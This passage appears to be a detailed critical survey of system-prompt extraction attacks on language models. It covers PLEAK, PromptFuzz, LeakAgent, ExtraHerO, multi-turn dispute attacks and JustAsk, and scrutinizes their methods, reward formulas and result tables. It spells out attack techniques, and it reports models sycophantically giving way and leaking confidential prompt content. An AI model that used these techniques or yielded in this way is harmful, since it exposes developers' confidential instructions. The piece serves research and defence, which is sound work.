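In a hypothetical 190-token prompt, the first token has a probability of 0.001 and each of the others has 0.99. One replacement in the query would double the first token's probability to 0.002. Another would leave it unchanged but raise each of the others to 0.995. Averaged over the whole prompt, the second replacement lowers the loss more, by 0.0050 compared with 0.0036, even though the model would still almost never begin the copy. Averaged over only the first 50 tokens, the first replacement lowers the loss more, by 0.0139 compared with 0.0049.

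The experiments used steps of 30 or 50 tokens, so short prompts span few stages. In the collection with the shortest prompts, the average length is 23 tokens and the step is 30, so a typical prompt fits into the first stage. The published rule also leaves out any prompt shorter than the current stage. Applied literally, this rule would remove most of that collection at the start, so the software presumably handles short prompts differently.

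### Combining several outputs

The attacker repeats the optimization to get several queries, sends each to the target, and keeps the longest text that any two answers share.

Suppose one answer contains a greeting followed by the system prompt, and another contains the system prompt followed by an invented conversation. Only the prompt appears in both, so comparing them removes the greeting and the conversation. The method needs at least two good answers and loses any sentence that either one omits.

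The gain should therefore be largest on exact match, as it was in the test on Poe applications, where using several queries instead of one raised exact match from 0.42 to 0.68 and substring match from 0.60 to 0.72.

### Offline results

For their offline tests, Hui and colleagues simulated applications with GPT-J, OPT, Falcon, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, five models of about 7 billion parameters released between 2021 and 2023. The scores measure how well optimization worked against small open models of that period, and newer models have to be tested separately.

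One of the five prompt collections consists of ChatGPT role descriptions. The researchers made the other four from language-research datasets: financial news sentences, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD2) and questions about social situations (SIQA). Prompts in these four contain an instruction and sometimes a few solved examples, so they look less like a product's prompt than the role descriptions do.

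The conditions favoured the attacker because the shadow model had the same architecture as the target, and the shadow prompts (16 by default) came from the same collection as the target prompts. The queries were 8 to 16 tokens long. Each cell gives PLEAK's substring match followed by its exact match.

| Prompts (average tokens) | GPT-J | OPT | Falcon | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
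| Financial news (57) | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.979 / 0.955 | 0.927 / 0.927 | 0.799 / 0.791 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (51) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.895 / 0.895 | 0.761 / 0.755 | 0.811 / 0.696 |
| Role descriptions (77) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.992 | 0.969 / 0.595 | 0.992 / 0.728 | 0.673 / 0.669 |
| SQuAD2 (190) | 0.747 / 0.691 | 1.000 / 0.990 | 0.978 / 0.937 | 0.938 / 0.917 | 0.785 / 0.783 |
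| SIQA (23) | 0.997 / 0.795 | 0.740 / 0.734 | 0.975 / 0.766 | 0.871 / 0.327 | 0.689 / 0.657 |

Substring match exceeds 0.9 in 15 of the 25 cells. The paper's text gives 15 of 20, which is correct if Vicuna is excluded, since none of its five scores is above 0.9. The researchers may have added Vicuna later without updating the sentence.

The two metrics differ most for SIQA on LLaMA-2. The output contained the whole prompt in 87% of cases, but most of those outputs also contained other text.

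Vicuna was the hardest target, with an average substring match of 0.75, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the other models. Hui and colleagues also single it out as fine-tuned on user conversations. GPT-J and OPT are base models, trained only to continue text, and PLEAK extracted nearly everything from them in most of the tests.

### Comparison with other attacks

Hui and colleagues compared PLEAK with the handcrafted queries of Perez and Ribeiro and of Zhang and colleagues. They also compared it with two optimizers that other researchers had built for jailbreaking, which means making a model produce content it would normally refuse to write. Prompt extraction requires the output to contain particular words in a particular order, not just the right kind of content, which is enough for a jailbreak.

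The first optimizer, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), also shortlists tokens by gradient and then checks candidates. Geiping and colleagues had used it for their extraction query, with 512 candidates per step and 500 to 3,000 steps depending on the problem. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026). The second, AutoDAN, is a genetic algorithm according to *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025). Such an algorithm keeps a group of candidate texts, recombines and alters the best ones, and repeats this over many generations.

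Hui and colleagues use one sentence to describe how they adapted each optimizer, stating that they replaced its goal with their own formula for choosing tokens. That formula relies on gradients, but AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm and does not need them, so it is unclear what the adapted version computed.

The table below averages the published scores over the five models. The last two columns separate the role descriptions from the other four collections.

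| Attack | Exact match, all prompts | Substring match, all prompts | Substring match, role descriptions | Substring match, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted (Perez and Ribeiro) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Handcrafted (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Adapted GCG | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| PLEAK | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

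PLEAK has the highest score on every combination of prompts and model, by both metrics. Its lead over the handcrafted queries is partly due to the choice of models, because those queries are instructions and base models aren't trained to follow instructions. On GPT-J, a base model, the two handcrafted sets reached average substring matches of 0.02 and 0.20, while PLEAK reached 0.95. The gap was much smaller on Vicuna, which is trained to follow instructions. There the handcrafted sets reached 0.32 and 0.34, and PLEAK reached 0.75.

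One row of the published results may contain an error, because Zhang and colleagues' queries have the same exact-match scores on SQuAD2 and SIQA (0.001 for OPT, 0.009 for Falcon and 0.054 for LLaMA-2). Correcting it could raise the queries' overall average by at most 0.04.

Both adapted optimizers did well on the role descriptions. Hui and colleagues attribute this to the similar pattern of those prompts, since a query that works on a few of them will probably work on the rest. On the other four collections, both optimizers had a lower average substring match than the better set of handcrafted queries.

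Hui and colleagues attribute AutoDAN's weaker results to optimizing for whole prompts at once, while PLEAK starts with the opening words. This is plausible for long prompts. On SQuAD2 with LLaMA-2, the adapted GCG scored 0.016 and PLEAK scored 0.938. But PLEAK also has a large lead on SIQA, averaging 0.85 against GCG's 0.28, where typical prompts are too short for a second stage. Something else must contribute, perhaps the combination of several outputs or the amount of tuning each method received.

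### What changes the result

The experiments on PLEAK's settings each vary one factor, usually with a single model and a single collection of prompts.

Using more shadow prompts substantially improved extraction. For role descriptions on LLaMA-2, substring match rose from 0.641 with two shadow prompts to 0.992 with eight, and exact match from 0.401 to 0.728. With only two, the search can settle on a query that works for those prompts but few others. The scores for eight prompts are identical to those in the main results, which reportedly used 16, so one of the two prompt counts is probably wrong.

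Longer queries also worked better. On SQuAD2 with OPT, substring match rose from 0.440 with 8 tokens to 0.903 with 10. Further tokens brought smaller gains, and going from 16 to 18 made little difference. With a longer query, the search has more combinations to choose from but must check more candidates.

The step-size experiment comes closest to testing incremental search directly. On SQuAD2 with LLaMA-2, both match scores fell as Hui and colleagues increased the step from 50 tokens to 200. A prompt of average length fits into one stage when the step is 200 tokens, so the decline is evidence that working in stages helps with long prompts.

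Other things being equal, longer prompts are harder to extract in full. Both match scores fell as the number of solved examples in the financial prompts rose from one to four. Across the collections, however, length does not predict success. SQuAD2 prompts are about eight times as long as SIQA prompts, but PLEAK's average substring match was slightly higher on SQuAD2 (0.89 versus 0.85). The two collections also differ in content, and the queries for SQuAD2 were twice as long.

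The target's decoding method, the rule for turning probabilities into text, also affects the attack, and the attacker usually cannot control it. Beam search keeps several partial answers in parallel and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and beam-sample combines the two.

| Decoding method | Substring match | Exact match |
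|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Beam-sample | 0.761 | 0.755 |
| Sampling | 0.646 | 0.557 |

Sampling lowers the scores because every token is another chance to deviate from the prompt. If each token of a 51-token prompt has a probability of 0.99, the model would copy the whole prompt in about 60% of samples. Beam search tends to return the full copy every time, as long as that copy remains the most probable answer.

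This experiment used role descriptions according to its caption, but Rotten Tomatoes according to the text. The text is probably right, since the beam-sample scores equal the main result for Rotten Tomatoes on LLaMA-2. This match also suggests that the main result came from beam-sample. If so, an application that uses plain sampling would leak less than the main table implies.

The search's starting point seems to matter less. On SIQA with Falcon, exact match was 0.994 from random tokens, 0.915 from a human-written sentence, and 0.991 from a mixture. But random tokens are the default, and exact match in the main results for the same prompts and model was only 0.766. If the other settings were also the same, two runs of one method differed by much more than the three starting points did, so small differences between scores in this study mean little.

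The researchers also tested queries optimized on English prompts against Chinese and German prompts, again with Rotten Tomatoes and LLaMA-2. Exact match was 0.574 for Chinese and 0.489 for German. They call these results "on par" with English, which is true compared with the 0.557 for sampling but not with the 0.755 in the main results.

### Computing cost

Hui and colleagues report that generating the queries for a 7-billion-parameter model takes two hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Most of the computation goes into checking candidate queries. With 16 shadow prompts, a 12-token query and a shortlist of 100 replacements for each token, each pass computes probabilities for 19,200 prompt-query combinations and changes at most one token.

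A larger set of shadow prompts makes the search more demanding. *Exploring PLeak*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes a version with about 6,000 shadow prompts, processed in batches of 300 to 600. A batch of 600 used nearly 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, even though the shadow model had only 3 billion parameters. Because the search often got stuck in local optima, the company ran it with several query lengths and random starting points, which multiplied the computing time.

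The attacker needs to optimize each query only once and can then send it to any number of applications. Trend Micro recommends a shadow model from the same family as the target, but the attacker may not be able to download one if the target's developer has released no weights.

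## Black-box search by mutation and reinforcement learning

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can still improve a query by sending it, scoring the answer, changing the query and checking whether the score rises. Each trial uses a request to the target, so the results depend on the query budget (the number of attempts the attack may make) and on how the attacker produces the next query. PromptFuzz has a language model rewrite existing queries, while LeakAgent trains a language model to write new ones.

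Both methods score an answer by comparing it with the true secret. The attacker doesn't have the secret for a real application, so both methods run the search on secrets the attacker already knows. Unlike PLEAK, they don't need a substitute for the target model, because anyone can give a commercial model a known system prompt through its API and run the search on that model.

### Rewriting existing queries

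Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program random or altered inputs until one makes it fail. Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PROMPTFUZZ*, adapted it to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions. PromptFuzz has GPT-3.5 lengthen, shorten or rephrase a query, combine it with another, or write a similar one, because flipping individual bits, as ordinary fuzzers do, would turn the query into gibberish.

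The queries and defences came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account with written instructions and try to break into other accounts. In the extraction half of the experiment, the instructions contain an access code, and an attack succeeds if the code appears in the output. Because the secret is a short code rather than the whole system prompt, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* treats PromptFuzz as a related method, not as a system prompt extraction attack. A query that reveals a code will not necessarily make a model copy out a long text.

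In the preparation stage, the program applies all five kinds of rewriting to 80 seed queries from the game and tests the 400 variants on 50 practice defences, which takes 20,000 requests. It keeps the 50 seeds whose variants worked best, gives each kind of rewriting a weight according to its success rate, and saves the 20 best variants of each kind as examples. The main stage then repeats these steps:

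1. The program picks a promising seed, using a tree search that also gives new seeds an early chance.
2. It picks a kind of rewriting, favouring those with high weights, and shows GPT-3.5 three saved examples that resemble the seed.
3. It tests the new variant on 150 other defences.
4. If the variant breaks at least one of them, the program adds it to the pool of seeds.

A full test takes 150 requests, so the budget of 150,000 requests, which cost about $30, covers 1,000 variants. Early stopping lets the program test more. It abandons a variant, and keeps it out of the pool, once the variant can no longer break at least half as many defences as the best one so far. For example, if the best variant has broken 90 of the 150 defences, a new one must break at least 45, so the program abandons it after 106 failures, when it can break at most 44.

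The table shows the percentage of the 150 defences that each method broke in the extraction task. GPTFuzz is an earlier jailbreaking fuzzer that Yu and colleagues adapted and ran with the same budget. They optimized the GCG queries on smaller open models because GCG needs gradients.

| Method | Best single query | Five best queries together | All queries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds from the game | 20.7 | 44.0 | 74.7 |
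| Five other handcrafted queries | 6.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| GCG | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPTFuzz | 35.3 | 62.0 | 80.0 |
| PromptFuzz | 64.9 | 84.0 | 92.9 |

PromptFuzz kept the variants that did best on these same 150 defences, so part of its lead over the handcrafted queries comes from selection. GPTFuzz had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two is fairer. To test new defences, Yu and colleagues entered ten of their best queries in the live game, five of them for extraction. Within two hours they ranked seventh among more than 4,000 accounts. Their attack success rate on the leaderboard was 14.1%, far below the 64.9% in the experiment, although their opponents included some of the best-defended accounts.

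The search also depends on its seeds. All 80 seeds failed against 38 of the 150 defences. When Yu and colleagues ran PromptFuzz on only those 38, its best query broke 23.7% of them, and all its queries together broke 68.4%. Rewriting can therefore find attacks that work where the seeds fail, but a single query that breaks many defences is much harder to find. Some of the most effective queries came from seeds that had performed poorly, which supports ranking seeds by the success of their variants.

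Removing any one component lowered the best extraction query's success rate by 2 to 6 points. Repeated runs varied by about 3 points (one standard deviation), so these differences are too small to rank the components. Three components clearly mattered in the other half of the experiment, where the goal was to make the model print a fixed phrase. Removing either seed ranking or early stopping lowered the best query's success rate from 75% to about 41%, and removing the saved examples lowered it to 57%.

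Yu and colleagues ran a small test on system prompts. They reworded six extraction queries to ask for the system prompt and submitted them by hand to 20 popular applications. They counted the best query as successful on 13 of them. They did not have the true prompts for comparison, so the count does not measure how complete or accurate the extracted texts were.

### Training a model to write the queries

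In *PrivAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and adjusts its weights to earn more. They renamed the attack from PrivAgent to LeakAgent in a 2025 revision.

Nie and colleagues argue that mutation wastes trials because it changes queries at random. They write that in a simple search on a grid, a genetic method needs at least three times as many visits as one that follows a gradient or a rule. However, a grid is a poor model of language, and PromptFuzz does learn which seeds and kinds of rewriting work. But the model that does the rewriting never improves, because its weights stay the same. Nie and colleagues also tried rewriting operations from earlier attacks and found them ineffective for extraction.

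LeakAgent's attacker model is Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model. In each round, it receives the same generic request to write a prompt and produces a query of 15 to 64 tokens. LeakAgent sends the query to a target whose system prompt is known, computes a reward from the answer, and updates the attacker model by proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes high-reward outputs more likely while limiting how much the model can change in one update.

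The attacker model learns from the target's answers only through the reward and never reads them. In the main tests, the researchers send five queries written in advance and do not adapt them to the target's replies.

### A reward for partial success

The simplest reward would be 1 if the target returned its exact system prompt and 0 otherwise. As in gradient search, this score gives little guidance when almost every query fails. If one query in 10,000 succeeds and the model writes 100 queries between updates, 99% of updates would have no successful query to learn from, so the search would be little better than random.

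LeakAgent's reward therefore gives credit for partial copies, which it measures with a sliding window. If E is the smallest edit distance between the true prompt and any stretch of the output with the same number of words, the similarity score is

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(−log E − 0.6)))

The formula in the paper defines E as a number of edits. Taken literally, that would defeat its purpose, because a prompt with a single wrong word would score 0.05. The constants make sense if E is the share of the prompt's words that need editing, so the software presumably divides by the prompt's length. The score then behaves as follows:

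| Share of words that need editing | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score S | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The score changes fastest around the middle of the range, where a somewhat better query gets a clearly higher reward. A good copy and a perfect one score almost the same. On this reading, an output with half its words wrong scores 0.61, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the attack recovered 70% of the text.

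The full reward also includes a small term for length:

R = 0.9 S + 0.1 / |length of output − length of prompt|

An output that is one word too long gains 0.1 from this term, and one that is ten words too long gains 0.01. The term is undefined when the lengths are equal, so the software must handle that case separately.

### Keeping the search varied

A language model tends to begin its answers to the same request in similar ways, and the first words strongly influence the rest. LeakAgent therefore chooses the first few tokens of each query more randomly. It does this by raising the temperature T in the formula that turns a model's raw scores z into probabilities:

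P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the model is choosing between two tokens with raw scores of 4 and 0, it picks the first 98% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 4. The program samples the opening from only the most probable tokens, so that it does not become gibberish, and returns to a normal temperature for the rest of the query. Nie and colleagues also describe lowering the temperature when rewards are high, but their formula depends only on a token's position.

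Reinforcement learning can also settle on one successful query and keep repeating it. To discourage this, the program stores every query with a reward above 0.9 and adds 0.2 to the reward of new queries that differ from the stored ones. This variety is useful to developers who want to find many weaknesses in a model. An attacker who needs only one working query benefits less directly, although variety may help the search find a better one.

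### Results on six models

Nie and colleagues took their system prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT role descriptions. They grouped similar prompts and assigned each whole group to either training or testing, which gave 88 training prompts and 58 test prompts. This keeps near-copies of training prompts out of the test set, but all the prompts are still role descriptions.

The comparison included 11 handcrafted queries from earlier work. The researchers also built ReAct-Leak, in which GPT-4o-mini writes a query and refines it over several attempts without training. For each method, they selected the five queries with the highest rewards on the training prompts and ran each ten times on every test prompt. All methods had the same request limit, and each black-box method took four to six hours to train and test.

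Each cell gives the average similarity score S followed by ROUGE.

| Target | Handcrafted | PromptFuzz | ReAct-Leak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.569 / 0.598 | 0.252 / 0.330 | 0.615 / 0.611 | 0.718 / 0.716 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.706 / 0.729 | 0.795 / 0.784 | 0.744 / 0.731 | 0.784 / 0.730 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.448 / 0.541 | 0.660 / 0.613 | 0.568 / 0.514 | 0.806 / 0.686 |
| GPT-4o | 0.471 / 0.522 | 0.655 / 0.612 | 0.599 / 0.562 | 0.745 / 0.767 |
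| GPT-4o-mini | 0.311 / 0.376 | 0.392 / 0.456 | 0.498 / 0.540 | 0.640 / 0.655 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.489 / 0.432 | 0.527 / 0.510 | 0.512 / 0.532 | 0.530 / 0.551 |

LeakAgent scores highest on five of the six models by both similarity and ROUGE. ROUGE is a useful check because LeakAgent trains on the similarity score itself. PromptFuzz beats LeakAgent by both metrics on Llama 3.1 70B, although Nie and colleagues write that LeakAgent has the best result on all six models. LeakAgent's lead in similarity over the best rival is only 0.003 on Claude 3 Haiku and 0.09 to 0.15 on the other four models where it leads. PLEAK, which the researchers could run only on the three open models, scored at most 0.124.

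PromptFuzz scored less than half as much as good handcrafted queries on Llama 3.1 8B, which is odd because a search that starts from existing queries should do at least about as well as good handcrafted ones. Unsuitable seeds or a failed run could explain this better than a general weakness of mutation. The result also puts PromptFuzz behind ReAct-Leak in the average over all six models, 0.55 to 0.59. Without Llama 3.1 8B, PromptFuzz leads by 0.61 to 0.58.

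ReAct-Leak is the best baseline for judging whether LeakAgent's training is worth the effort, because it also uses a language model to write queries but doesn't train it. LeakAgent scores higher on every model, by 0.11 on average. Nie and colleagues conclude that a small trained model can outperform a larger one that only receives instructions. However, the only untrained attacker they tested was GPT-4o-mini, which was a cheap model even in 2024. A more capable model might have closed the gap without training.

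Scoring only the best of the ten answers raises all the results, especially for methods whose scores vary widely. A real attacker could not reliably identify the best answer. Suppose one query always scores 0.6, while another scores 1.0 a tenth of the time and 0.1 otherwise. The second query averages 0.19 per answer, but its expected best of ten is 0.69, so it would rank above the first. Without the average over all ten answers, readers can't tell whether this affected the ranking. On the other hand, the table averages over five queries, which may understate what an attacker could achieve by trying all five and using the most convincing answer.

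### Which parts of LeakAgent matter

To test each part of the design, Nie and colleagues changed one at a time and reran the attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the reward with ROUGE or embedding similarity lowered the result, and removing the bonus for varied queries lowered it by about 10%. With a fixed temperature, training was slower, but the final result was close to that of the full version. The higher temperature therefore seems to help more by reducing the number of requests than by improving the final queries.

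These differences are hard to interpret because training is unstable. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, and that some runs fail. A 10% difference between two versions could come from the seed if each version had only one run. So could small gaps in the main table, which doesn't report variation between runs. An attacker can repeat a failed run, but each repetition takes more requests and computing time.

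The researchers also concede that their method often produces random combinations of tokens instead of coherent text. They say this while discussing both system prompts and their other task, extracting training data, so it may apply mainly to the latter. To the extent that it applies to system prompts, it undercuts one reason they used a language model as the attacker, which was to get natural-sounding queries.

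### Search guided by written feedback

ExtraHerO, the 2026 attack by Li and colleagues, uses written comments instead of a reward, which is a single number and cannot show which part of the system prompt is missing. One language model sends a query. A second reads the answer, updates a draft of the system prompt and describes what the draft lacks compared with a general template for such prompts. The first model uses this description to write the next query. The attack begins with an outline of the whole prompt and then works on its parts separately.

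Li and colleagues call the description a "text gradient" because it gives a direction for the next change, but the method computes no derivative. The method doesn't need the true prompt because it uses the template instead. Zheng and colleagues don't need the true prompt either, because they check whether repeated extractions agree.

A third component of ExtraHerO decides when to stop. It measures how many new words each draft adds:

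G = (number of new distinct words) / (number of distinct words in the previous draft)

If a draft with 100 distinct words gains 8 more, G is 0.08. The component also measures the cosine similarity between successive comments. Thresholds of 0.15 for G and 0.90 for similarity gave the best results. The search stops when G stays below its threshold and the comments hardly change. If the comments hardly change but G is high, the search restarts, because Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is inventing text. A target revealing a long system prompt piece by piece could produce the same pattern, so the rule may sometimes interrupt a successful extraction.

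On GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, some of them over 4,000 tokens long, ExtraHerO recovered 30.9% of the structural keywords on average, compared with 20.0% for the best rival, a fixed handcrafted attack. The handcrafted attack scored higher on ROUGE-L (19.8 out of 100, versus 16.5), so ExtraHerO recovered more of the specific content but less of the wording. The comparison doesn't show whether written feedback works better than mutation or training, because it leaves out PromptFuzz and LeakAgent and uses much longer prompts than their evaluations did.

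The ablation suggests that the feedback does most of the work:

| Version of the attack | Structural keywords (%) | Sentence similarity (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.96 | 28.90 |
| Written feedback | 17.08 | 75.03 |
| Written feedback, working part by part | 13.55 | 75.03 |
| Written feedback, with the stopping and restart rules | 14.27 | 75.03 |
| All three | 21.47 | 78.33 |

Working part by part and the rules for stopping and restarting each lowered the keyword score when added alone, but raised it when combined. Li and colleagues explain that working part by part can trap the search in one section unless the rules stop or restart it. That is possible, but the three partial versions have exactly the same sentence similarity, which is surprising for separate runs of an attack that involves randomness. Only the large effect of the feedback is clear from these figures.

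*Learning to Inject* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for a related attack. It trains a model to write text that makes agents perform unwanted actions, but the reward does not measure whether the agents reveal their system prompts.

The targets in these experiments are no longer leading models. Yu and colleagues ran their search on a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024. Nie and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, all of which have successors, and Li and colleagues still chose GPT-4o for their 2026 chatbot tests. None of the three searches needs the target's weights, so an attacker could run any of them on a newer model, but how much it would extract can't be predicted from these scores.

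## Attacker models that adapt over a conversation

PromptFuzz and LeakAgent send each query in a separate conversation, but a human attacker would usually continue the conversation after a refusal and look for a way around it. A language model acting as the attacker can do the same, building on anything the target has already revealed.

### A second message in the same conversation

Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, measured how much a single follow-up message increases prompt leakage. They built a question-answering assistant on each of ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. The assistant's prompt contained task instructions and two short documents relevant to the user's question. In the first message, the attacker asked an ordinary question about news, finance, law or medicine and requested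 the prompt. In the second, the attacker disputed the model's answer and repeated the request. The researchers counted an attack as successful if ROUGE-L recall reached 90% for either the instructions or the documents.

The average success rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second. It rose from 1.6% to 99.9% for GPT-4, but only from 28.7% to 43.2% for Gemini Pro. Some of these successes leaked only the documents. For the seven closed models, the share of runs that leaked instructions rose from 10.4% to 79.3%.

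The real increase may be even larger. In a small sample checked against human judgments, 36% of the leaks that the researchers' ROUGE test flagged after the first message were false alarms, compared with 4% after the second.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give way when a user disagrees with it. They tested the parts of the attack separately on a smaller set of questions. The table shows success rates after the second message, in percent.

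| First message | Second message | All models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Dispute only | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary question | Dispute and request | 57.5 | 46.0 |
| Question and request | Request only | 47.2 | 22.5 |
| Question and request | Dispute and request | 86.5 | 100.0 |

Leaving out the dispute lowered GPT-4's rate from 100% to 22.5%, and leaving out the first request lowered it to 46%. Sycophancy therefore explains much of the effect, but a model that has already received one request also seems more likely to comply with the second.

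This attack follows a script. The researchers prepared the second message in advance, so it did not depend on what the model had answered.

### A judge that questions the target

Sternak, Runje and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach*, had a language model question an assistant and read its answers. The attacker only has to recognize the system prompt, not recover it. They wrote a prompt for the assistant of an invented car company, with confidential discounts for Europe and Croatia, and a second version that names the USA and Texas instead. An agent called the judge sees both versions, questions an assistant that has one of them, and then either decides which one the assistant has or answers that it doesn't know. Another agent compares the two prompts beforehand and advises the judge. All the agents run on GPT-4o-mini.

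The researchers borrowed their measure, the judge's advantage, from cryptography:

Adv = Pr(judge answers "original" | original prompt) − Pr(judge answers "original" | altered prompt)

The judge's advantage is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it is always right. In 40 conversations with each version of the assistant, the advantage was 0.65 without protection, 0.225 with protective instructions in the prompt, and 0.1 when a second language model also filtered the answers.

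This is a stricter test of secrecy than extraction because a single revealing detail is enough to tell the versions apart. In one exchange, the judge asked the unprotected assistant about price reductions, and it offered one for customers in Croatia. The assistant revealed the discount by following its prompt, without copying it out. A discount that the assistant is supposed to offer will appear in its answers sooner or later, so no defence can reduce the advantage to zero against every judge while the assistant still does its job.

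A low advantage is weaker evidence, because a more capable judge might have succeeded where GPT-4o-mini failed. The 0.1 is also a difference of only four conversations in 40, which could easily be chance if the judge answered "original" about half the time with either prompt.

### How JustAsk chooses its next move

Zheng and colleagues posted their paper on the JustAsk attack in January 2026 and revised it in June. The attacker is a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and call other models. It works from a list of 28 strategies that the researchers wrote. Fourteen need only one message, and the other 14 arrange such messages into a longer conversation. Structural strategies change the form or setting of the request to try to find a case that the target's safety training did not cover. Persuasive strategies use social pressure to exploit the conflict between the target's training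 to be helpful and its training to refuse.

The attack on one target repeats these steps:

1. The agent ranks the strategies by how well they have worked and how often it has tried them.
2. It picks one, taking into account what it knows about the target.
3. It writes the messages and sends them, over one or more turns.
4. It compares the extracted text with other extractions from the same target and computes a consistency score.
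5. It records a success if the score is at least 0.7 and a failure otherwise, and updates its statistics.

The agent's weights stay the same throughout. What it learns is in its notes and statistics.

The ranking uses a rule called the upper confidence bound (UCB), which comes from research on a gambler's problem. The gambler has to choose between slot machines with unknown odds, and each pull of an unfamiliar machine gives information but might waste a coin. For a strategy s, the score is

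UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the share of attempts with strategy s that succeeded, nₛ is the number of attempts with s, N is the number of attempts across all strategies, and c, which Zheng and colleagues set to √2, weights the second term. The first term favours strategies that have worked, while the second gives a bonus to strategies with few attempts, because their true success rates are still uncertain.

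Suppose the agent has made eight attempts with two strategies. Strategy A succeeded in 4 of 6 attempts and strategy B in 1 of 2. A scores 0.67 + 0.83 = 1.50, and B scores 0.50 + 1.44 = 1.94. The agent therefore tries B next, although A has the higher success rate. If B fails, its score falls to 1.54 while A's rises to 1.52, so the agent tries B again. If B fails again, its score drops to 1.32 and the agent returns to A.

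The published algorithm leaves less room for such choices than the formula suggests. It sets all the counts to zero for each target and stops at the first success. Until then every attempt has failed, so r̄ₛ is 0 for every strategy and only the bonus differs. With 28 strategies and a limit of 20 attempts per model, an agent that followed the algorithm literally would never repeat a strategy. Past successes can affect the choice of strategy only if the agent carries their record over from earlier targets. It probably does, since Zheng and colleagues mention transfer between models. The result for each model would then depend partly on which models the agent attacked before.

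The JustAsk researchers say it needs no handcrafted prompts and discovers strategies by itself. The agent does write the wording of its prompts and find its own combinations of strategies. By the researchers' count, the strategies allow about 4 trillion different ten-turn conversations. But the agent chooses among individual strategies that people designed, and the researchers still have to add any new ones.

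The reward is the consistency score, which here is the average of two embedding similarities. Self-consistency compares two extractions by the same strategy, and cross-skill consistency compares extractions by different strategies. Any text that the target reliably repeats earns the reward, so the agent has no incentive to keep searching once it gets a stock self-description.

### Forty-one successes

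Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 models released between December 2024 and January 2026. They used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface. All 41 models reached the threshold, and the groups differed only in how long the attack took.

| Group | Models | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open weights | 23 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned versions by other developers | 6 | 1.3 |

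The researchers take this as a sign that companies with closed models invest more in safety. Closed models vary widely, though. A single-message strategy worked on at least seven of the 12, so a few models with long conversations must account for most of the 4.8-turn average. The number of turns can also vary a lot for a single model. GPT-5.2-codex, one of OpenAI's coding models, is among the resistant ones, and the paper describes successful attacks on it that took two and eleven turns.

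The first attempt extracted the system prompt from about 85% of the models. A consistency score needs at least three extractions, two by the same strategy and one by another, so the counts of attempts and turns presumably exclude messages the agent sent only to check its results.

The 100% depends heavily on the threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.7 after looking at how the scores of successful and failed attempts were distributed, and it lies just below the weakest results. UI-TARS, a model from ByteDance, passed with 0.715. Stricter thresholds give much lower success rates:

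| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pass | 100% | 90.2% | 73.2% | 46.3% |

Averaging the two kinds of consistency also lets a high score offset a low one. At least six of the 41 models scored below 0.7 on one of the two. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, for example, had a self-consistency of 0.931 but a cross-skill consistency of only 0.650. Repeating an approach produced nearly the same answer, while changing the approach produced a noticeably different one, as one would expect if the question shaped the answer more than a hidden text did. Even these figures are uncertain, because according to the caption of the full results table, the researchers recorded self-consistency for only two models, yet the table gives a value for every model.

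For the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Zheng and colleagues summarized the result for general readers by writing that JustAsk recovered the hidden instructions "nearly every time". Their own grading of the recovered texts supports a more modest claim:

| Grade | Content | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The prompt's own text | 2% | 1 |
| Strong semantic | Detailed structure, specific rules and priorities | 29% | 12 |
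| Weak semantic | Basic identity and general guidelines | 68% | 28 |

More than two thirds of the successes are in the lowest grade. The paper illustrates a successful extraction with two texts of this kind. In both, an invented assistant names its developer, describes itself as helpful, harmless (or safe) and honest (or truthful), and says it declines harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, well above the threshold. Almost any commercial assistant could give either answer, whatever its system prompt contains.

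### Was there a prompt to extract?

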